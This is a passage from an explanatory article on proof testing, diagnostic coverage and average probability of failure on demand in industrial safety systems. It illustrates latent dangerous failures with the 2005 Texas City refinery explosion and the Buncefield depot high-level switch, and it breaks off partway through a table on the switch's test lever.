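# Proof testing, diagnostic coverage and latent dangerous failures in safety systems

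## How a safety system fails without anyone noticing

A safety system is equipment that brings a plant, a vehicle or a machine to a safe state when something else goes wrong. A chemical reactor, for example, may have a pressure sensor, a small computer that reads the sensor, and a valve that cuts off the feed when the pressure passes a limit. Engineers call the whole chain a safety function. The valve is the final element, the part that acts physically. Any event that requires the chain to act is called a demand.

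A safety function may go years without a demand, and a broken one can look exactly like a sound one in that time. A shutdown valve that has stood open for three years because nothing went wrong looks the same from the control room as one that has seized open. Engineers therefore test such equipment at intervals, build automatic self-checks into it, and use failure records to calculate how likely it is to be out of action when a demand comes. The core of that calculation is a single line of algebra, and most of the difficulty in the subject lies in whether its assumptions hold in a real plant.

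### Equipment that runs and equipment that stands by

When equipment in constant use breaks down, people find out. If a cooling pump stops, the temperature climbs and an operator goes to look. A driver would likewise notice a steering failure, but ordinary driving doesn't show whether the car's airbag would inflate.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standards in this field, built the distinction into the first edition of IEC 61511, its standard for the process industries (IEC, 2003), which separates "demand mode" functions from "continuous mode" ones. If a demand-mode function fails dangerously, a hazard follows only when the process or its ordinary control system also fails, whereas a dangerous failure of a continuous-mode function leads to a hazard without any further failure unless somebody steps in. IEC put the practical boundary at one demand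 a year. Real demands on standby protection are usually much rarer. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) gives the common range as one in 10 years to one in 10,000 years.

The two modes need different measures. For equipment in continuous use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, since each one could cause an accident. With standby equipment, an accident happens only if a demand arrives while the protection is out of action. Engineers therefore use the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the probability, averaged over time, that the safety function will not act when a demand comes.

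### Kinds of failure

Engineers call it a safe failure when a safety function acts unnecessarily, and a dangerous failure when it becomes unable to act. An automatic check may detect or miss either kind, which makes four combinations. A household smoke alarm can fail in all four ways.

| | An automatic check catches it | No automatic check catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe failure | The alarm's electronics register that the sensor is drifting towards false alarms, and a fault lamp lights before the alarm sounds | The sensor drifts and the alarm goes off at night with no fire |
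| Dangerous failure | The battery runs low and the alarm chirps | A decorator paints over the vents; the green lamp stays lit, but smoke can no longer get in |

Everything that follows is about failures like the painted-over alarm. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and the aviation term for such a hidden failure is "latent". The table uses "undetected" for both safe and dangerous failures, but an undetected safe failure is noticed within seconds because it sets off the alarm. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) describes a dangerous one as lying dormant until somebody tests the equipment or a real demand arrives. This handbook, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, sets out a calculation method that the Norwegian petroleum industry uses widely.

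Whether a fault is safe or dangerous depends on the installation as well as the part. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve actuator that loses hydraulic pressure. The loss is dangerous if the valve needs pressure to close, but safe if pressure holds the valve open against a spring, because the spring then closes the valve and the plant shuts down. "Safe" is a relative term, since an unnecessary shutdown interrupts production, may send gas to the flare, and forces the operators through a restart, which has its own hazards.

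IEC's 2003 definition of a "safe" failure covers any failure without the potential to put the safety system in a hazardous state or leave it unable to function. This can include trivial faults, such as a slight oil leak from an actuator, that neither trip the plant nor disable the protection. Hauge and colleagues put these faults into a separate "non-critical" class because counting them as safe inflates the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. IEC uses this fraction in deciding how much redundancy a design needs. Suppose a device has 100 failures over a long period, of which 20 are dangerous and undetected. Its safe failure fraction is 80 per cent. Adding 100 trivial faults to the count raises the fraction to 90 per cent, although the device still has 20 dangerous undetected failures over the same period.

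Failures also differ by cause. Random hardware failures come from natural degradation, such as a relay wearing out or a seal hardening. Systematic failures come from a mistake in design, installation, operation or maintenance, or from stress beyond what the designers foresaw. Hauge and colleagues' examples include a valve installed backwards, a gas detector in the wrong place, an actuator too weak for the pressure it works against, and a sensor isolated for maintenance and never reconnected.

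IEC and the Norwegian group disagree over whether to include systematic failures in the calculation. IEC argues that engineers can quantify random failures because they occur at predictable rates, but that the events behind systematic failures are too hard to predict for statistics to apply. It says designers should reduce systematic failures through good procedure and leave them out of the calculation. Hauge and colleagues count both kinds. They point out that systematic failures can be the largest contributor to the total, and that failure rates drawn from field records already include some of them. They also report that the failure rates manufacturers predict are often at least ten times lower than those plants have historically seen, and they name the omission of systematic failures as one important reason. Systematic failures are harder to forecast for a particular site, but an operator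 relying on a valve to close needs a figure that covers both kinds of failure.

### Tests and their coverage

An automatic self-check, a periodic test or a demand on the system can reveal a dangerous failure. Only the first two can reveal it in time, because a demand occurs when the system is already needed.

A diagnostic test is an automatic self-check that runs while the equipment is in service. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the fraction of the dangerous failure rate that these checks detect. A proof test is a periodic test, usually manual, to find the dangerous failures that the self-checks miss so that they can be repaired. Proof test coverage (PTC) is the fraction of these dangerous undetected failures that a given proof test can find.

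Self-checks are good at detecting a lost signal, a reading outside the possible range, or a disagreement between two sensors that measure the same thing. They never catch every fault, and detecting a fault helps only if there is a response to it. Hauge and colleagues distinguish between a detected fault that shuts the plant down automatically and one that only raises an alarm, which an operator then has to act on. They also define coverage more broadly than the IEC, which counts only automatic checks, by including faults that staff notice between tests, such as when a control-room operator sees that a reading has not moved for days. Staff detect much less this way at installations with few or no people and in equipment on the seabed.

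Brissaud and Oliveira, who worked for the certification company DNV, write the split as a set of products. If λD is the rate of all dangerous failures, then

λDD = DC × λD (detected by self-checks)

λDU = (1 − DC) × λD (undetected by self-checks)

and λDU divides again into a part PTC × λDU that proof tests reveal and a part (1 − PTC) × λDU that only a real demand reveals. One of their worked cases has a diagnostic coverage of 50 per cent and a proof test coverage of 90 per cent. Of every 100 dangerous failures, self-checks then catch 50, proof tests catch 45, and 5 stay in the equipment until a demand or a complete overhaul. In a less favourable case, with coverages of 25 and 70 per cent, more than 22 of every 100 stay there. The two coverages in these cases are assumed inputs. In practice a manufacturer usually derives the diagnostic figure from a component-by-component analysis of how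 the device can fail.

### The arithmetic for one device

Take a single device and start the clock at the end of a proof test that has found every fault and left the device in working order. Dangerous undetected failures arise at a constant rate λDU, in failures per hour. The probability that the device has survived t hours is e^(−λDU·t), so the probability that it has failed is

p(t) = 1 − e^(−λDU·t) ≈ λDU·t

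The approximation holds while λDU·t is small. No automatic check reveals the failure, so nobody repairs it, and a device that fails in March is still dead in October. The probability of finding the device dead therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero, reaches about λDU·T when the next proof test falls due after an interval T, and drops back to zero once people have tested and repaired the device. Plotted over several years it makes a row of saw teeth. Each tooth is a triangle, and the average height of a triangle like this is half its peak:

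PFDavg ≈ λDU·T / 2

The same result follows without a graph. A failure that occurs at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for half the test interval, T/2, on average. Failures occur at a rate λDU, so the device cannot provide protection for a fraction λDU × T/2 of the time.

Averaging the exponential itself, without the approximation, gives the exact form:

PFDavg = 1 − (1 − e^(−λDU·T)) / (λDU·T)

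Expanded as a series, this is λDU·T/2 − (λDU·T)²/6 plus smaller terms, so the simple formula is always too high, by a proportion of roughly λDU·T/3. When λDU·T is 0.1, the excess is about 3 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty in the failure rate. Few safety devices have a λDU·T anywhere near 1, but at that value the device is more likely than not to fail between tests, the excess is 36 per cent, and the exact form is the one to use.

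For example, a λDU of one in a million per hour is 1,000 FIT (one FIT is one failure in a billion device-hours), or one dangerous undetected failure in about 114 years of service. If the owner proof tests a device with this failure rate every year (8,760 hours), its PFDavg is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. On average, the device is unable to work for 38 hours a year without anyone knowing. Just before the yearly test, the probability that it has failed is 0.0087, twice the average. If the tests are only every five years, the average rises to about 0.022, equivalent to some eight days of lost protection a year, and the peak before each test is 0.043.

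Detected failures add very little downtime by comparison. Brissaud and Oliveira use a mean repair time of 24 hours in some of their cases. If self-checks caught every dangerous failure of the example device, and a crew always repaired it within a day or so, it would be dead for about 0.000024 of the time, some 180 times less than with yearly proof tests alone. A claim of high diagnostic coverage is so valuable to a manufacturer because it means that more failures will disable the device for only about a day, instead of half a year on average.

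### Safety integrity levels

IEC sorts safety functions into four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions with rare demands, each band spans a factor of ten in PFDavg. The reciprocal of PFDavg is the risk reduction factor. For example, a function with a PFDavg of 0.01 responds successfully to 99 of every 100 demands, which cuts the frequency of the accident by a factor of 100. The last column of the table gives the longest proof test interval at which the example device still meets each band's limit, calculated with the formula.

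| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor | Longest test interval for the example device |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | about 24 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | about 2.3 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 12 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 8 days |

The example device falls in the SIL 2 band when tested yearly and in the SIL 1 band when tested every five years. If the owner changes the maintenance plan from the shorter interval to the longer one, the same hardware provides only a fifth of the risk reduction.

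The last column is arithmetic and no more. A lone device does not become a SIL 4 system because somebody tests it every week, since IEC also sets requirements for redundancy and for the care that goes into design. A SIL belongs, moreover, to a complete safety function, and when the probabilities are small they add along the chain. If the sensor, the logic and the valve were each as good as the example device, the function as a whole would have a PFDavg of about 0.013 with yearly tests. That is SIL 1, even though each part taken alone would sit comfortably inside SIL 2. (Two devices in parallel, either of which can do the job, score far better than one, provided that no single cause disables both.)

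Hauge and colleagues observe that a safety function can meet its target for average probability of failure even though the probability exceeds that target for part of every test interval. If the example device is tested every two years, its PFDavg is about 0.0088, which is still SIL 2. But the probability that it has failed passes 0.01 after roughly fourteen months, so for the remaining ten months of each cycle the people near it have less than SIL 2 protection. The average is a fair summary over a whole career or a whole fleet of plants, but it understates the probability of failure for a site about to begin a risky operation in month 23.

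### From fractional dead time to IEC 61508

Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries were using this arithmetic by the early 1970s, before today's terms came into use. They called the result "fractional dead time", the share of its life for which a protective device cannot work. In 1972 Green's *Quantitative Assessments of System Reliability* explained it to chemical engineers. Green managed the Systems Reliability Service of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and much of his failure data came from nuclear installations on land.

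Green divided faults into "revealed" and "unrevealed", which correspond closely to today's detected and undetected. Repair of a revealed fault starts at once, so the dead time depends on how long the repair takes. For an unrevealed fault, it depends on the time between checks. He then drew the timeline of a protective system tested at regular intervals, in which the system is dead from each failure until the next test. A demand causes an accident only if it arrives while the system is dead, so the probability of the hazard is the probability of the demand multiplied by the mean fractional dead time. If the example device is tested yearly and a demand arrives once in ten years, an unprotected demand occurs about once in 2,300 years. With tests every five years, it occurs about once in 460 years.

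His table of failure rates lists 0.14 faults of all kinds a year for an ordinary pressure switch of the time. If all of those faults had been dangerous and unrevealed, a switch tested once a year would have been out of action for nearly 7 per cent of the time.

According to *Risk Analysis Applied to Flameproofing of Diesel Exhaust Systems* (Mogan, Gray and Stewart, 1975), de Heer of the Dutch State Mines, like Green, showed that risk can be calculated from the frequency of the hazard, the failure rate of the protective device and the frequency of inspection alone. The modern term, PFDavg, describes the same quantity. Rausand's textbook definition, quoted in *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, equates it with the long-run proportion of time during which the equipment cannot perform its safety function.

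Formal standards came once computers began to take over protective duties from relays and relief valves. *Functional safety* (2016), a paper for a Melbourne conference on safety control systems, lists guidelines from the British Health and Safety Executive in 1987, the American standard ISA S84 in 1996, IEC 61508 in 1998 (with a second edition in 2010), and IEC 61511 in 2003. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries.

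As of December 2026, the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. IEC (2026) closed the final vote on the third edition on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Among the changes to Part 6, which contains guidance on the calculations, IEC (2026) lists corrections to formulas and explanations of when they apply, new guidance on estimating failure rates from field experience, and examples of how to account for failures of the diagnostic function itself. These failures can also go unnoticed. For IEC 61511, the list of current parts that IEC (2026) issued in February shows Part 1 in its 2016 version with a 2017 amendment.

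### The conditions behind the formula

Brissaud and Oliveira calculated PFDavg for the same set of systems by four methods, from approximate equations to computer simulation, and got very similar results. This suggests that the choice of method is seldom the source of error in a PFDavg figure. All four methods used the same inputs and largely the same assumptions about how equipment fails and how people test it. The formula λDU·T/2 uses a stricter version of these assumptions, in which every proof test is perfect.

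The failure rate has to be constant. IEC justifies this on the grounds that a device contains many components that degrade at different speeds, so the device's failures arrive at a steady rate even though each one is unpredictable. This is reasonable for electronics in mid-life but weaker for a valve that corrodes or a seal that hardens, and Hauge and colleagues warn that a constant rate may be a simplification for some equipment. The error matters most when an owner wants to lengthen the test interval, T. Doubling T doubles the PFDavg if the rate is constant, but quadruples it if each proof test includes a full overhaul and the failure rate grows in proportion to the time since the last overhaul.

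The proof test has to find every dangerous failure, and analysts often assume that it does. Hauge and colleagues describe several ordinary tests that do not. A technician who checks a gas detector by feeding test gas through a special port does not learn whether the main ports are clogged. Applying pressure directly to a transmitter's diaphragm bypasses the pipe that connects it to the process, so the test misses any blockage there. A valve that closes smoothly in a low-pressure test may fail to close against the full pressure of a real emergency. Failures that the test cannot find accumulate from one interval to the next, and they add a term to the formula that more frequent testing does not reduce.

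The formula also holds only if, whenever a test finds a fault, the crew repairs it fully and restores the device to as-good-as-new condition without introducing another fault.

To test a safety function without shutting down the plant, technicians often override it or isolate it from the process, and they have to undo this afterwards even if the test found no fault. Hauge and colleagues give loops left in override and isolation valves left closed as typical operating errors. Such an error is present from the start of the test interval, so it stays hidden for all of T, while a random failure stays hidden for half of T on average. If one test in a thousand ends this way, it adds 0.001 to the PFDavg however often the tests take place. Testing the example device monthly instead of yearly should cut its PFDavg to a twelfth, but with this error rate included, the PFDavg falls only from 0.0054 to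 0.0014, about a quarter of the yearly figure.

A less noticed condition is that T has to be the test interval the plant actually keeps. If a yearly test slips to eighteen months, the example device's average rises from 0.0044 to 0.0066, and no drawing or certificate will show the change. Another is that the device's time out of service during tests and known repairs has to be negligible, or the owner has to account for it separately. Hauge and colleagues prefer a separate account because operators who know the protection is down can take precautions, and they note that repairs to subsea equipment can take long enough to matter.

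Finally, demands have to be rare. Suppose the example device faces ten demands a year. Multiplying ten by 0.0044 gives 0.044 accidents a year, but the device has only 0.0088 dangerous undetected failures a year, and each can cause only one accident before it is discovered. The product is therefore five times too high. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, similarly found that the standard PFD formulas for a two-channel system remain usable but become excessively conservative as demands become more frequent. This condition is the safest to violate because the error makes the equipment look worse than it is, whereas an imperfect test, a botched repair or a forgotten override makes it look better.

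## The Texas City level alarm, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. In the minutes before it, flammable liquid poured into a vessel whose high-level alarm did not sound. BP classed the alarm as critical, and technicians tested it every six months. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, later took the alarm apart and explained in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) why those tests would not have found its fault.

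The accident began in a 52-metre distillation tower that operators were restarting after a month of maintenance. For about three hours that morning, they pumped liquid in while little or none flowed out. The liquid reached the top and spilled into a pipe meant for vapour, and at about 1:14 p.m. the pressure opened three relief valves. About 196,500 litres flowed through them in six minutes, most of it into the blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such discharges. The drum filled, liquid spouted from its stack, which was open to the air, and at 1:20 the vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck.

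By the CSB's timings, liquid reached the drum a little over five minutes before the explosion. The control-room operator saw the tower's pressure jump and announced over the radio that the drum alarm had not sounded. The crew attributed the pressure to trapped gas or a lack of reflux (condensed liquid pumped back into the top of the tower) and kept trying to relieve it. The broken alarm misled them, because they took its silence as a sign that the drum was not filling. The control system registered the alarm only at the moment of the explosion, along with hundreds of others. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, which summarises BP's investigation, also reports that the alarm first sounded at 1:20.

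According to the CSB, a working alarm might have given operators time to sound the evacuation signal, and some of the people nearby might have escaped. It would not have prevented the release. An alarm protects people only if somebody acts on it, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action at 0.1, or 0.01 at best.

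### A float with a hole in it

The alarm sensed liquid with a displacer (which the CSB also calls a float), a body suspended in a small chamber beside the drum. Pipes connect the chamber to the drum, so liquid should stand at the same height in both. As liquid rises around the displacer, it supports part of the displacer's weight, equal to the weight of the liquid pushed aside. This reduces the load on a rod, which moves up and trips an electrical switch.

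The investigators found a small corrosion hole in the float, which was full of liquid. A flooded float loses most of its buoyancy, so it would have sunk to the bottom of the chamber or sat too low to trip the switch. The CSB could not determine when the hole formed, but it was probably there before the day of the accident, because the float contained water, sediment and a hydrocarbon mixture unlike the liquid in the tower. Operators had also reported trouble with the alarm before. Fire damage prevented any test of the complete switch, so the hole is the likely but unproven cause of the alarm's failure to sound.

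Technicians commonly tested the alarm by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which they called "rodding". This checks the switch, the wiring and the control-room display. It does not check whether rising liquid will lift the float, as it must in an emergency, because a rod lifts a flooded float as easily as a sound one. The manufacturer and industry guidance recommended raising the liquid level in the chamber instead. If the float were flooded, the alarm would then stay silent or sound at the wrong level, and the technician would know that something was wrong.

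BP had no written procedure for testing this alarm, and its database of critical alarms listed it as a low-level alarm on a cooling-tower sump. The procedures for other high-level alarms in the same unit told technicians to "rod float to activate", so technicians who did this were following the refinery's normal practice. Because the trouble kept recurring, staff also steamed out the pipes between the chamber and the drum every week. Steaming could clear a blocked pipe but not reveal a hole in the float.

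### The tower's own level instruments

The operators did not know that the tower was overfilling, because its level transmitter showed a level that was normal for a startup and falling. The transmitter also used a displacer and covered a span of 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. Once liquid covers a displacer completely, a further rise in level adds no buoyancy, so the reading cannot increase. It can still fall if the liquid becomes less dense, because buoyancy also depends on density.

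In workshop tests, the CSB found that the transmitter, when fully submerged, would read 100 per cent in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The liquid in the tower was lighter, at about 0.67 when cold and 0.55 at 150°C. As the furnace heated the tower, the reading fell from 97 per cent to 78 per cent, which is 0.55 divided by 0.705. The control room displayed 78 per cent at 1:04 p.m., when the liquid was 48 metres high. The operator thought the fall was normal because, in his experience, the level dropped as the tower warmed up.

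The transmitter's error was a systematic failure. No part had broken, but its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process with a different liquid, and nobody had updated it. Calibrating the transmitter against the old sheet would have left the error in place. Technicians said they did not have the data sheets anyway, because BP kept them in an engineer's office.

The tower had two high-level alarms. One took its signal from the transmitter and sounded at 3:09 a.m., while the night shift was filling the bottom of the tower, and stayed on until the explosion. The other was an independent switch set at 2.4 metres, and it never sounded. The CSB found the switch's parts worn, misaligned and binding. Staff had reported it as faulty several times in the previous two years. Maintenance records show closed work orders for it, but workers told the CSB that nobody had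 completed the repairs. The night shift's filling amounted to a realistic test of the switch, since real liquid passed its set-point some ten hours before the explosion, but nobody noticed that its alarm had failed to sound, so the failure was not reported.

The tower had a sight glass, a window in its side for checking the level by eye, but residue had made it unreadable for years. Technicians needed it to calibrate the transmitter and the alarms because they had no other way to see the true level. The day before the explosion, they began checking the critical alarms, but a supervisor told them there was no time. The supervisor then initialled the startup procedure, recording the checks as complete.

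### A formula for tests that miss failures

The formula λDU·T/2 assumes that every test finds every failure. With a test like rodding, two different delays apply. A jammed switch stays hidden until the next test, for half of T on average. A holed float stays hidden until somebody replaces or fully overhauls the device. If that happens at intervals of L, the average delay is half of L. The proof test coverage, PTC, gives the share of failures with the shorter delay, so

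PFDavg = PTC·λDU·T/2 + (1 − PTC)·λDU·L/2

The consultants David Green and Ron Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give the same formula, with L as the interval between perfect tests.

Suppose the yearly test of the example device finds 70 per cent of its dangerous undetected failures, and the owner replaces the device after 15 years. The first term is 0.7 × 0.0044, or 0.003. The second is 0.3 × 0.000001 × 131,400 / 2, or 0.020. The total is about 0.023, compared with 0.0044 before, which moves the device from SIL 2 to SIL 1. It is out of action for an average of 200 hours a year instead of 38.

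Nearly 87 per cent of the total comes from failures that the test cannot find, so monthly tests would reduce the total only from 0.023 to 0.020. A better test or an earlier replacement reduces it far more, as the table shows for the example device with yearly tests.

| Proof test coverage | Replaced after 5 years | Replaced after 10 years | Replaced after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
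| 90% | 0.0061 | 0.0083 | 0.011 |
| 70% | 0.0096 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 50% | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.035 |

To stay in SIL 2 for 15 years, the device needs a test that finds about 91 per cent of its dangerous undetected failures.

A 15-year average also does not show that the device becomes steadily less dependable. With 70 per cent coverage, the average probability that it has failed rises from 0.0044 in its first year to about 0.041 in its fifteenth. By then, the device could have passed 14 tests and still be about nine times as likely to have failed as in its first year.

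When a proof test has low coverage, demands must also be less frequent to count as rare. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than one, using the longest test interval for any part of the device. With one demand every ten years, the product is 0.1 for failures that a yearly test finds, but 1.5 for failures that remain until the device is replaced after 15 years. A real emergency is then quite likely to occur while such a failure is still present.

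### Estimating coverage

Green and Bell recommend estimating a device's proof test coverage by combining a failure mode and effects analysis with engineering judgement. The analyst lists every way the device can fail dangerously, assigns each a failure rate, and decides whether the test would reveal it. The coverage is the total rate of the dangerous failures that the test would reveal divided by the total rate of all dangerous failures.

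The CSB's consultants made a list of this kind for the drum alarm, with six possible causes of failure but no rates. The table applies both test methods to the list.

| Possible cause | Pushing the float up with a rod | Raising the liquid in the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Control board does not display the alarm | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Control board does not detect the switch's signal | Reveals it | Reveals it |
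| Electrical switch not properly attached | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Electrical component shorted | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Float has failed | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Liquid does not fill the chamber | Misses it | Reveals it only if the liquid enters through the pipes from the drum |

Rodding reveals four of the six, but its coverage is not necessarily 67 per cent, because the six are not equally likely. If corrosion of the float, which rodding does not reveal, caused half of all dangerous failures in that drum, coverage would be below 50 per cent.

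HSE gives the example of a shutdown valve that gets a full test only every four years and a partial test, which moves the valve part of the way, every three months. The rates in the example are purely illustrative.

| Failure mode | Failures per year | Does the partial test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
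| Other, unknown | 0.006 | No |

The partial test reveals 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year, a coverage of 56 per cent. Adding partial tests to the full tests lowers PFDavg from 0.032 to 0.015. HSE points out that even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014.

The last entry, for unknown failures, is the most important. HSE assumes that the test misses these failures. If an analyst assumed that the test finds them, coverage would be 94 per cent and PFDavg would be 0.004, which would put the same valve in SIL 2 instead of SIL 1. The difference comes from a judgement about failures that nobody has identified, not from any test result. HSE's assumption is the safer one, and a reader of any coverage claim should check which assumption the analyst made.

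Some manufacturers' safety manuals state the coverage of a particular test method, so the owner does not have to work it out. The figure holds only if technicians use that method. If an owner uses the manual's figure for a liquid-level test but technicians test with a rod, the calculation does not apply to the test they perform.

### Simulated signals and real demands

A test that uses a simulated signal does not check the parts of the safety function before the point where the signal enters. At Texas City that point was the float, which the rod moved in place of the liquid. A technician who disconnects a pressure transmitter and feeds a current into the wiring tests the logic and the valve, but not the transmitter or the pipe that connects it to the process.

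A test that uses the real liquid can still miss an error that depends on temperature. The CSB tested the tower's transmitter in place at ambient temperature. With its displacer submerged, the transmitter read slightly less than 100 per cent, and a technician would have seen little wrong with that. The large error appeared only when the liquid was hot.

HSE's technical guidance on control systems calls for tests under the conditions the equipment would face in an emergency, end-to-end tests at suitable intervals that include the connecting pipes, and written procedures that state what counts as a pass. Green and Bell add that a procedure should specify details such as the point at which the device should act, the tolerance on that point and how long the function should take to respond. They recommend that a senior, competent person try out each new procedure on the equipment before the procedure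 goes into use. Rodding could not have met these requirements, because it does not show the liquid level at which the alarm would sound.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for its inspectors last updated in March 2023, lists reasons why tests miss failures, and some of them are reasonable. Testing a canister of explosion-suppression powder destroys it. Other tests are impossible while the plant is running, or would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material.

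There are serious objections to realistic testing. The most realistic test of the tower's independent switch would be to overfill the tower, which would create the very emergency the switch is meant to prevent, without knowing whether the protection works. Shutting a plant down for a test loses production and adds a startup, which is dangerous. The CSB cites a 1996 analysis by Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, which found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation. Operations Engineer's *testing of safety systems* concedes that end-to-end testing with the system out of service "may rarely be achievable because of operating constraints". Tests can also leave a device disabled, as one did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

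The drum alarm was relatively easy to test, since the recommended test needed liquid only in a small chamber, not in the drum. For harder cases, HSE accepts a test short of emergency conditions if the owner explains how else the remaining failures will be detected. It also allows different test intervals for different parts of the chain, so a plant can do a simple test every year and a fuller one at each planned shutdown. Where no test is possible, the owner can replace the part more often. Replacing the example device after five years instead of 15 brings it back into SIL 2 with the same 70 per cent test. Cost and danger can justify a weaker test, but the calculation should still use that test's actual coverage rather than 100 per cent.

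Stewart (2017), in the trade publication *Valve Magazine*, argues that low proof test coverage is not a bad thing in a device with automatic self-checks. Whether that is right depends on which failures the self-checks detect. Of every 100 dangerous undetected failures in the example device, the yearly test finds 70 and misses 30. If new self-checks caught 50 of the 70, the proof test would find only 20 of the remaining 50, so its coverage would fall from 70 to 40 per cent. PFDavg would improve only from 0.023 to 0.021, because the 30 failures the test misses would remain. If the self-checks caught those 30 instead, PFDavg would fall to about 0.003.

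## The Buncefield high-level switch, 2005

Less than nine months after the Texas City explosion, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. A switch at the top of the tank should have shut off the incoming pipeline. The switch could pass its monthly test every time and still fail to protect the tank, because a technician finishing the test could leave it disabled until the next one.

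HSE and the Environment Agency investigated together as the "competent authority" under Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. They held back much of what they found until the criminal trials ended, then published it in 2011 in the report *Buncefield*.

### From a stuck gauge to an explosion

At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005, unleaded petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The tank was on a site belonging to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture of Total and Chevron run by Total's staff. A gauge measured the level and a computer displayed it in the control room. At 03:05 the displayed level stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. The gauge also supplied the signal for three high-level alarms, so none of them could sound. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the lower of two flow rates recorded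 that night, another 1.4 million litres entered the tank before it overflowed.

The supervisors usually relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. They had one screen showing the levels in all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others. Two pipelines were delivering large batches of unleaded petrol, and the COMAH Competent Authority found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Staff elsewhere controlled the pipeline into Tank 912, and HOSL's supervisors could not see its flow rate. The rate rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The supervisors' screen also showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that.

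By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the tank's roof. The independent high-level switch, set above the gauge's three alarms, neither closed the valves nor sounded its own alarm. In the still air a white cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped, somebody pressed the fire alarm. This started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

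The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one. It happened on a Sunday morning, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025) reports that 600 businesses and more than 2,000 homes were affected.

### Inside the switch

Tank 912 had a deck that floated on the petrol. The switch, made by TAV Engineering, sat on the tank's roof with a weight hanging from it. If the petrol rose too far, the deck would lift the weight, allowing a carrier holding a magnet to move up inside the switch. The magnet would then operate a reed switch, a pair of thin metal contacts that respond to a magnetic field, and the contacts would start the alarm and the shutdown.

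A lever on the outside let a technician test all this without overfilling the tank. Raising the lever lifted the magnet carrier, just as a rising deck would. The same model could also detect a low level, which the technician tested by pushing the lever down. In normal service the lever had to be horizontal.

In 1996, TAV changed how its switches were secured after a test. HSE's *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches* describes both designs. Switches made from 1987 had a small plate instead of a lever. After a test, the technician turned the plate into a slot in the switch's body and padlocked it, though the slot alone would have kept it from moving up or down. The 1996 design replaced the plate with a larger lever, which was easier to reach and needed fewer parts, but it had no slot. Only a padlock through two aligned holes held the lever level. Without the padlock, gravity and the hanging weight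 could pull the lever down.

Once the lever had dropped, internal stops kept the magnet carrier from rising as far as the reed switch, so the contacts would not move however high the deck lifted the weight.

TAV had studied whether the new design still did everything the old one did, but had not carried out a full failure mode and effects analysis, which would have covered what happened if somebody left the padlock off. TAV instructed technicians to relock the lever after a test, but described the padlock as a security feature. Many users took this to mean protection against tampering, and those with a fenced and guarded site saw no need for the padlock.

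### A like-for-like replacement

The switch that failed in December 2005 was 17 months old. It had replaced a switch from the early 1980s that had no test lever, only a pull cord added on site. When the older switch failed, HOSL asked its instrument contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, for a replacement. Motherwell based the order on records of earlier purchases, apparently without checking what was on the tank. TAV did not ask what the switch was for. All three companies treated the job as a like-for-like replacement. Motherwell fitted the new switch on 1 July 2004 without its padlock.

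HOSL's new switch also had double-throw contacts instead of the older single-throw ones. In the older arrangement, the magnet normally sits beside the reed switch and holds the contacts closed, and the alarm sounds when the magnet moves away in either direction. In the new switch, the magnet normally sat below the reed switch, and the alarm would sound only if the magnet rose. TAV had intended the double-throw version for tasks such as starting pumps and thought it inadvisable for alarms, but its published documents did not explain the difference.

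The table shows what the change did to a switch with the 1996 lever.

| Position of the lever | Magnet normally beside the reed switch | Magnet normally below the reed switch (Tank 912) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Alarm sounds if the deck lifts the weight | Alarm sounds if the deck lifts the weight |
| Raised for a test | Alarm sounds | Alarm sounds |
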